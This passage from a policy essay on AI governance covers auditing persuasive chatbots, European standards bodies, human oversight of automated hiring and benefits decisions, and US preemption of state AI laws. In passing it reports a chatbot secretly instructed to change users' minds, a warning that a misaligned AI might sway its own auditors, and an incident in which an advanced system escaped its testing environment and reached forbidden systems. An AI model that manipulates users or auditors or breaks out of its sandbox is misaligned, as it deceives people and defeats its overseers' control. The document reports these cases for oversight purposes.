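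A label can expose a fake video of a candidate, but it does little to reduce persuasion. Everyone in the basic income experiment knew they were using a chatbot, but they didn't know it had instructions to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign website that takes editorial responsibility could therefore publish hundreds of AI-written articles without labels after one person skims them.

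The democracy article in the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) only requires governments to take measures that "seek to protect" democratic processes. A government could satisfy it without examining what chatbots tell voters. The convention has been opened for signature but is not yet in force. Its explanatory report suggests measures to counter disinformation and cybersecurity measures against foreign interference in elections. The report also states that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those for political advertising.

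### Detecting influence across many conversations

Suppose a company employs reviewers to read its chatbot's answers. A user asks about losing a job to automation. The chatbot gives sensible advice, then adds that some economists doubt a basic income would help. The remark is relevant and arguably true, so a reviewer approves it.

At the rate in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a reviewer who read 100 conversations would find about three that mentioned basic income, and could not tell from those three whether the chatbot told other people the opposite. The harm is in the pattern across conversations, as it was in the pattern across equally qualified applicants in the hiring experiment.

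Crude attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this soon became public.

Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers. But a simple audit could miss a chatbot like their own, which argued against whatever each user believed, because its arguments for and against might roughly cancel out across all users.

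Auditors would therefore need test accounts with different stated views. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions about work and money from accounts that favour a basic income, and the same 1,000 from accounts that oppose it. An ordinary chatbot criticises basic income in about 10 answers to each group. If the chatbot being audited does so in 40 answers to supporters and 10 to opponents, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

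A company might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. A regulator could reduce that risk by also inspecting the chatbot's instructions and a random sample of real, anonymised conversations. This audit measures what the chatbot says. To learn whether the chatbot changes opinions, researchers would need to compare randomly chosen groups of users, as Velez and colleagues did.

Persuasive AI could also weaken oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with goals its developers did not intend might sway the people who audit it. They did not test this, but their participants had trouble spotting false claims, which suggests that auditors should check evidence themselves instead of relying on a system's account of its own behaviour.

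### Who sits on the standards committees

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but gives little detail on how a provider must prove this. The European standard on human oversight will fill in much of that detail, and most companies will probably follow it even though it is voluntary. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying heavily on standards could shift regulatory power to private organisations.

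National standards bodies send experts to the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI Act's standards. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so a large software company can take part in every meeting while a tenants' association or a small charity can't. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society.

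These numbers do not prove that companies get the text they want. Their engineers know how the systems work. Companies often disagree, but they share an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. European-level consumer and worker organisations can comment on drafts, with some EU funding, but they have no vote.

The Act also created an Advisory Forum to give the Commission outside advice, including on its requests for standards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI analytics company. That balance is more even than the committee's, though the Forum cannot vote on a standard either.

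### Who can read the standards

People have traditionally had to pay standards bodies to read standards that determine much of what a law means in practice. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. According to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021.

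The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024 in case C-588/21 P. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), the Commission had relied on an exception that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, while the non-profits had relied on the public interest in disclosure. The court found that the public interest prevailed because people need to be able to read the law.

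The judgment concerned only four standards. *European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards* (2024), by the UK trade association BEAMA, predicts that the ruling will apply in practice to requests for any harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Legal scholars disagree about how much further it goes. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) calls the ruling's reach ambiguous, but argues that the EU must now publish such standards without waiting for a request.

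A rejected job applicant could use this right to check what the hiring tool's provider should have done. But the ruling covers only texts that are part of EU law, which drafts are not, so the right applies only after the committee has finished its work, too late for anyone to use it to influence the standard. National bodies invite public comments on drafts, as Germany's did on the oversight standard, but a benefits claimant is unlikely to hear about this or to have two months to study a technical text.

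### Countries outside the main blocs

A company in Kenya that sells a hiring tool in the EU must comply with the AI Act, but Kenya has no seat in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Kenya has more say in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each full member has one vote. But some of the poorest countries are not full members and generally observe without voting. Even countries that can vote have little influence without experts who can follow the drafting for years.

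Treaty negotiations can leave countries out too. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention is in Africa. The 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers outnumbered these states.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe now encourages countries worldwide to seek to join the convention. These countries can decide whether to join, but others have already agreed the text and the duties it imposes. Nearly every government has a seat at the United Nations, but the UN's dialogue on AI produces no binding rules.

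### Institutionalised distrust

Giving more people a say in the rules would not make the individual overseer more reliable. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from evidence that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Democracies face a similar problem with officials, so they hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than assume that officials will behave well. These checks give citizens a reason to trust the government.

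Laux derives six principles from this idea. The table applies them to the benefits agency that uses software to recommend cuts.

| Principle | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Reviewers give reasons for approving a cut as well as for rejecting one. |
| Periodical mandates | Reviewers serve for two years, and an outside panel decides whether to renew them. |
| Collective decisions | Two people decide the hardest cases. |
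| Limited competence | Reviewers can stop a cut but cannot alter the software or set their own targets. |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can challenge a decision in court, and reviewers answer for carelessness. |
| Transparency | The agency publishes how many wrongful cuts its reviewers catch. |

Nobody has tested the six principles together, and some have drawbacks. If reviewers leave after two years, the agency loses the people who know the software's weaknesses best. A collective decision helps only if each reviewer forms a view separately. Fixed terms may suit senior overseers better, such as the official who can halt all cuts. That official has more power to abuse, and having to justify keeping the job regularly gives them a reason to use that power well.

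### Asking citizens

Governments and companies have tried involving the public more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less social bias than a similar one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Ordinary people can produce usable rules, but Anthropic remained free to decide whether its products would follow them.

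Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected people in 2024 to discuss online scams and false information. They supported stricter requirements for platforms to verify advertisers, and a law passed that July included such requirements. Legislators might have passed it anyway, because scams were already a major public concern.

Neither exercise involved writing a technical standard. A citizens' panel usually meets for a few days, while a standards committee may work for years, so a panel would need a narrow question.

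### Who should decide what counts as good enough

Defenders of the present system reply that technical detail needs experts. Legislators can't design a screen for every AI product, and a law that specified such designs would soon be out of date. Defenders add that elected bodies keep the final say, because they write the legal duty and can change it. The Commission decides whether a standard fits the law, and the European Parliament or a national government can formally object to one. However, they can object only after the committee has settled the text, and the Commission, not Parliament, then decides on the objection.

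Automation bias is a good test of this reply. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and a standard has to turn that requirement into something an inspector can check. For example, it could require a test in which recruiters review applications that include some deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

Experts should decide how many planted errors the test needs, because this is a statistical question that a vote in Parliament would not help answer. With only 50 planted errors, recruiters who would normally catch 60% of errors could easily score from 46% to 74%. With 400, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%.

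The pass mark is different because raising it protects more people but takes more of reviewers' time. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 1,000 rejections a month, of which 40 are wrong. If recruiters catch 60% of the errors, 16 good applicants are rejected, and if they catch 90%, four are. If catching 90% takes ten minutes per application instead of three, the employer pays for about 117 extra hours of work a month to prevent 12 wrongful rejections, or nearly ten hours for each.

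Engineers have no special authority to say whether a pass mark of 90% rather than 60% is worth the cost. Employers would bear that cost and applicants would get most of the benefit, and the committee contains many more people from companies than from groups that might speak for applicants. Parliament could set the pass mark itself, or require the Commission to set one after a public consultation, and leave the design of the test to the committee. A citizens' panel could also discuss the pass mark, because choosing it requires no knowledge of software.

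A pass mark for providers would not cover the employer, who decides whether recruiters get three minutes or ten. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Only legislators can extend a legal duty to the employer, since a committee can only describe how to meet it.

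## Arguments for and against uniform rules

If a legislature requires recruiters to catch 90% of a hiring tool's mistakes, the rule applies only in its own territory. Other governments may set the same threshold, a different one or none, and the company that sells the tool has to account for each government's choice.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international bodies to ask whether AI needs a central one. They found that a central body would be more efficient and have more political power, but could be slow and brittle and would struggle to attract many countries while keeping its rules strict. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system. They studied international institutions, but similar trade-offs arise when a federal government considers replacing state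 laws.

### Lower costs and rules that fit badly

President Donald Trump made the cost argument in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he described state-by-state regulation as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

A simple formula shows how much a company could save. Suppose complying with one regime costs *F*, the company sells in *n* jurisdictions, and it can reuse a share *s* of the work from the first in each of the others. The total cost is then:

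*F*[1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

The table uses invented figures for a company that sells a hiring tool in five jurisdictions, with *F* at €30,000.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five regimes, nothing reusable | €30,000 × 5 | €150,000 |
| Five regimes, 70% of the work reusable | €30,000 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) | €66,000 |
| One regime | €30,000 × 1 | €30,000 |

A single regime would save the company €120,000. Interoperability that let it reuse 70% of the work would save 70% of that, or €84,000. This percentage always equals *s*, whatever *F* is, so it can be calculated without official cost estimates, which can be hard to find. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost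 businesses.

How much compliance work a company can reuse across states depends on how similar the laws are. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which both apply from 1 January 2027. A company could probably train its reviewers once, because both states expect a reviewer to understand the software's output and to have authority to change the decision. But it would need different notices for each state. California requires a notice by the time the business collects the data, with an explanation of how to opt out. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice, but requires a fuller explanation after a decision goes against someone.

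Governments can also raise *s* without adopting the same law. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not require a lender to send a rejected borrower a second notice if the one it already sends under federal credit law contains what Colorado requires. The bill also lets schools use the procedures they already have under federal student privacy law. Crenshaw asked Colorado for more of this kind of interoperability.

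A common rule can be more burdensome than the rules it replaces, because it has to deal with problems from every place and sector. Raposo similarly objected that the EU's general standards may fit neither hospitals nor schools well. Colorado's legislators faced the same difficulty within one state. They found that what an explanation should contain may vary between sectors such as lending and education, and told the attorney general to account for this in the detailed rules.

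If a common rule cost €45,000, the company in the example would still save €21,000 compared with interoperability. But a company that sells in only one of the five jurisdictions would pay €15,000 more than it does now. Total costs would rise if there were more than seven such local companies for every five that sell everywhere.

A start-up that sells software nationwide may well suffer most from a patchwork of state laws, since it has few lawyers and many sets of rules to follow. But some state laws exempt small companies. California's rules, for example, apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. A common rule without such thresholds would give many small companies duties they do not have today.

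The formula also leaves out what is often the largest cost of oversight, the reviewers' time. An employer's software might propose 1,000 rejections a month in each of the five jurisdictions. If recruiters who cost €30 an hour spend ten minutes on each, reviewing them costs €300,000 a year. Identical rules would not reduce that cost unless they also required less review. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for documents, notices and tests than for review.

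### Races to the bottom and weak common standards

Governments that want to attract AI companies may compete by weakening their rules, and a common rule would prevent this. Cihon, Maas and Kemp discuss a related problem, forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever institution suits them best. They think a well-designed central body could deter it, but add that forum shopping can sometimes be useful. Amodei's case for slowing all the leading AI companies together has the same logic.

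The risk of a race to the bottom depends on whether companies can escape a rule by moving. An employer cannot avoid Colorado's law by putting its software on a server in Texas, because the law protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a Colorado business assesses for an opportunity in the state. A company that develops AI models can more easily choose where to work. The risk is therefore a better argument for common rules on developing AI than on using it.

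American states have not obviously been racing to weaken their rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order warned them not to. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models.

Opponents of uniformity fear that governments will agree on the weakest rule acceptable to everyone. The outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where any country could block a decision, somewhat supports this fear. In the United States, critics raised the same concern about the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the current floor on state legislation and "turns it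 into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A *floor* is a minimum that states may exceed, while a *ceiling* prevents them from going further. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would have turned the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national ones, so people in the other 47 states would have gained. But Californians would have lost a law that makes every developer publish a summary of its training data, because the draft required such transparency only of the largest developers. They would also have lost part of a law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, with only voluntary standards to replace it.

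A common floor can prevent a race to the bottom without forcing strict states to weaken their laws, but it saves companies less money than a ceiling. If all five jurisdictions in the cost example adopted a common minimum that costs €30,000 to meet, and each then added requirements costing €5,000, the company would pay €55,000. Under a ceiling, which bars additional requirements, it would pay €30,000.

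### Equal rights and different values

From January 2027, a job applicant in Colorado who is rejected with the help of software can ask for a human review. An equally qualified applicant in another state may have no such right, even if the same company used the same software. Supporters of common rules see this as unfair, because a person's need for protection does not depend on where they live. Wolters Kluwer has proposed a common benchmark of explanation and human review.

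But people in different places may disagree about what counts as fair treatment. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". This included *disparate impact*, in which a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. Trump objected in his order that such a law may force AI models to produce false results. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law, arguing that requiring companies to prevent disparate impact, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity", violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

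This disagreement affects what a human reviewer should do. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants with career breaks lower, and more women than men have taken one. Under the view behind Colorado's 2024 law, a recruiter who moves these applicants up because the ranking disadvantages women is correcting discrimination. Under the Justice Department's view, the recruiter may be treating applicants unequally because of their sex. Anyone testing how many errors the recruiter catches would have to count the override as a success under the first view and a mistake under the second.

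Not every difference between laws reflects different values, though. Nobody cites legal tradition to defend reviewers who sign decisions without reading them. California and Colorado have different political histories and wrote their rules separately, yet both require a reviewer who understands the output, looks at other evidence and can change the result. Governments that disagree about discrimination could probably still agree on these requirements.

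### Harms that cross borders and harms that stay local

A state cannot protect its residents from every AI system that might harm them. If a developer in California releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a narrower bill that the two representatives introduced in July to deal with such risks. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, mentioned an incident that week in which an advanced system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access.

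One set of rules has clear advantages for such systems. Fifty states cannot each hire enough specialists to inspect the same few laboratories, and a state with no laboratory has little power over a developer elsewhere. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI. But it opposed passing the draft as written and recommended a similar bill that would displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

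Many other harms stay local. When a benefits agency in Denver wrongly stops a payment, a family there goes without money, and an official in Washington is unlikely to know which local office can restart it. The sponsors of the June draft accepted this distinction. Their draft would have displaced state laws on developing AI models but kept laws on using them, along with general laws on civil rights, employment and privacy.

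Human oversight falls on both sides of this line, because the developer builds the screening software and the employer supplies the recruiter. Colorado's law requires developers to give their customers instructions for human review and to describe the software's known limitations. This duty falls on developers but exists to protect people from local decisions. If federal law displaced all state duties on developers, a recruiter in Denver might have to oversee a tool without knowing where it tends to fail.

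### Certainty and experiments

Companies find it easier to comply with a rule if they know what it will be in two years. Obernolte said the July bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan said it would give them a single standard to build on. A company that knows the rules can design an override screen once, instead of rebuilding it when another state passes a law.

But a single rule can also change, as when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Rules provide certainty only if they stay the same, and one government may find it as hard to keep its rules unchanged as fifty governments would.

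Separate rules also let governments learn from each other. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court judge, wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. For example, the June draft took its main safety requirements from three state laws. Carson argued that state lawmakers have acted on technology over two decades while Congress stalled. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn about locking in an inadequate structure, and suggest watching whether a fragmented system organises itself before replacing it.

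The case for state experiments is particularly strong for oversight because researchers do not know which arrangements work best. California will rely on its opt-out or human appeal, while Colorado will let people request a review after a decision goes against them. If researchers could compare how many wrongful rejections each approach corrects, other states could copy the better one.

State experiments reveal very little unless someone measures their results in the same way. Colorado requires companies to keep records that demonstrate compliance, but those records need not show how many wrongful decisions the reviewers missed. The two states' rules also cover different businesses and decisions, so a simple comparison of their reversal rates would be misleading.

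### The US dispute over preemption

Under *preemption*, federal law displaces state or local law. Congress can preempt state laws on AI, but a president acting alone cannot repeal them. Trump's December 2025 order therefore pressured the states in other ways.

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and made states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill was not to preempt state laws on child safety or on states' own purchase and use of AI, so a state could still decide how its benefits agency reviews cuts.

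Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC has opposed each federal step since. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to override state laws either.

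The White House sent its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it wanted to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state powers. "Undue" is very open to interpretation. An employer might consider a two-minute review of each rejection an undue burden, while an applicant might consider it far too little.

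The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June was more precise. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The preemption would have expired after three years to make Congress revisit the subject. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the federal government, which would have reduced the risk of relying on one enforcer. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

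An expiry date limits the damage that a bad common rule can do, but three years is a long time in AI. A state that discovered a new danger in the first month would have had to persuade Congress to act or wait almost three years. The expiry date would also have weakened the argument that a common rule gives developers certainty, since they could not know which state laws would apply in the fourth year.

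The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules for deployers and users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption of state safeguards, and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

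Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report on a bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September. The draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many. A federal power to block dangerous models would protect people in every state, but it wouldn't help a job applicant whom an ordinary hiring tool wrongly rejects. If the bill overrode state laws on hiring, that applicant could lose a right to human review and get nothing comparable in return.

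In November Trahan changed position on preemption, the main point in dispute. A summary of an updated FRONTIER Act calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Trahan's announcement of 19 November, carried by Targeted News Service, said that the full text would follow.

A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective, and this can be hard. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions show the difficulty, although the FRONTIER Act would not displace them.

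| Question | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover small businesses? | Only those that meet one of the privacy law's thresholds | Yes, and non-profits too |
| Does it cover insurance and public benefits? | No | Yes |
| Does it cover software that only assists a human decision? | No, if the human involvement passes a three-part test | Yes, if the output materially influences the decision |
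| Can people avoid the automated decision? | Often, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | The main right is to a review afterwards |

Colorado's law better protects a person applying to a small charity, while California's may be better for someone who does not want software to assess them at all. A court could compare the two laws one provision at a time, but it could not sensibly rank them as a whole. A federal minimum standard would therefore have to specify the points of comparison, such as whether a state gives people at least as much time to appeal as the standard requires.

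At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes the House more likely to pass minimum federal standards that states could exceed, but any bill would also have to pass the Senate.

Over the year, the House sponsors first proposed barring all state laws about developing models, then barring state laws in three areas, and finally setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Every version kept national rules for the developers of the most powerful models, so each still reflected the arguments about cross-border harm and scarce expertise. The broader argument that 50 sets of rules are too expensive persuaded fewer people. It is weakest for local decisions, which no version of the House bill would have stopped states from regulating.

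### What happened to Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but StateScoop reports that in August 2025 state legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. Technology companies had criticised its likely costs and effect on innovation, and Governor Jared Polis supported the delay.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, then sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined the request to suspend the deadlines.

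The legislature replaced the law before the court ruled. The new act passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and its duties start on 1 January 2027.

No court decided the case, so it did not establish whether the federal government can stop a state from regulating AI this way. It is also unclear how much federal pressure changed the law. Four months before Trump's order, Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law, so they had doubts of their own. The lawsuit gave them another reason to act quickly.

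The new law concentrates on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond. EPIC says it removes many important safety and testing requirements. But the law's definition of "meaningful human review" is one of the most detailed in any statute. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output and its limitations, and must not "default to the system output".

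A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on a score and a summary would clearly fail this test. The last requirement nearly bans automation bias, although an inspector would need test cases with known answers to detect that bias.

The right to this review is weaker than the definition. People get it only on request, after a decision has gone against them, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 6,000 applicants a week could argue that rereading hundreds of files is not reasonable. The attorney general had to adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start.

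Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people who believe that a company broke it cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Crenshaw wanted the rules delayed by at least another 12 months, or else introduced in stages, with human review early on. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the offer is not binding. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

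A company that started preparing in 2024 has therefore faced three start dates and two laws before any duty applied, which supports the complaint about uncertainty. But most of that uncertainty came from one state changing its own law and from a federal lawsuit against it, and would have arisen even if the other 49 states had passed nothing.

Colorado's replacement law also brought the state closer to California's approach. Both states now give people notice and define what a human reviewer must be able to do, though neither adopted the other's text and no federal law made them converge. This is one case, but it is the kind of self-organisation that Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggest looking for.

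### Which parts of oversight could be uniform

No experiment or audit has identified an oversight arrangement that works in every sector and country, so a government that imposed one complete design everywhere would be guessing. Experienced radiologists and online volunteers responded to wrong advice very differently, and a method that suits a benefits office would be far too slow for an AI agent that takes 240 actions an hour. But governments could agree on how to describe and measure oversight while still disagreeing about how to organise it.

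| Part of oversight | Where to set it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an error, an override and a human review | Common | Override rates mean little if each place counts them differently. |
| Basic content of logs | Common | Software can record the same events wherever a company uses it. |
| Form for reporting incidents | Common | A fault found in one place probably exists wherever the same version is in use. |
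| Method for testing reviewers | Common, with cases from each sector | Researchers and regulators can compare results. |
| Reviewer's access to evidence and authority to change the outcome | Common minimum | A review without them cannot correct anything. |
| Share of errors that reviewers must catch | Each sector and jurisdiction | It depends on how much harm an error does and what people will pay to avoid it. |
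| Who reviews | Each sector and jurisdiction | A head scan and a welfare claim need different expertise. |
| How long a review takes | Each sector and workplace | Cases differ in difficulty, and some harms happen in seconds. |
| Remedy | Each jurisdiction | It depends on local courts, benefits and employment law. |

Logs would be the easiest to standardise. Each entry could record the software version, its output, when the reviewer opened the underlying file, the final decision and the reason for it. An investigator in Colorado could then read records from Spain without learning a new system. But an employer could use the timestamps to push reviewers to work faster, so a common rule on logs would need to limit their use in decisions about reviewers' pay or dismissal.

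A common incident form would help most with software that many organisations share. Suppose a Spanish supermarket finds that its hiring tool has started rejecting applicants whose foreign qualifications it cannot read. Employers in four other jurisdictions use the same version, but each sees only a few such applicants, so none of them would notice a pattern. A regulator who received all five reports might see it within weeks.

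Regulators could agree that every test of human oversight must report both the share of the AI system's errors that reviewers corrected and the share of its correct outputs that they overrode. If a provider tested its screen in one jurisdiction, others could then accept the result, but every employer would still have to test its own staff.

A shared test could also become less reliable as people adapt to it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases, and providers might design screens that help only with those cases. If five jurisdictions used the same flawed test, it would mislead all five. They could reduce this risk by changing the cases regularly and checking the results against appeals and later outcomes.

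A uniform minimum review time would be harder to defend. Ten minutes would be too short for the benefits agency's difficult cases and too long for obvious ones. A payment to a fraudster would be gone before the reviewer was allowed to stop it. A regulator would do better to set the share of errors that reviewers must catch and let each employer work out how much time that takes.

Remedies vary for similar reasons. A rejected applicant needs the decision reviewed before the vacancy closes, a claimant needs payments to continue, and a patient needs a corrected report. Countries also have different courts and appeal bodies. A treaty that prescribed one remedy for every case and country would probably be vague, like the ILO's platform work convention, which calls for a review "as appropriate".

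Critics could object that leaving so much to local choice brings back the race to the bottom, because a government could require reviewers to catch only 5% of errors. The common minimum would prevent the worst cases, in which the reviewer cannot see the evidence or change the decision. The common measurements would make other weak rules visible. If one state's reviewers caught 20% of wrongful rejections and a neighbouring state's caught 70% with the same software, voters and journalists could ask why. Publicity is a weaker safeguard than a legal limit, and a government that does not care about rejected applicants could ignore it.

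This division can be applied to the cost example. If definitions, logs, incident forms and provider tests account for €21,000 of the €30,000, the company can reuse 70% of its work in each additional jurisdiction and pays €66,000 for five. That is €36,000 more than under a single regime, or €9,000 for each of the four additional jurisdictions that make their own choices about reviewers, time and remedies. A state that wants employers to reread a rejected application before the vacancy closes can consider whether the rule is worth €9,000 for every company that has to adapt to it, plus the cost of the recruiters' time.
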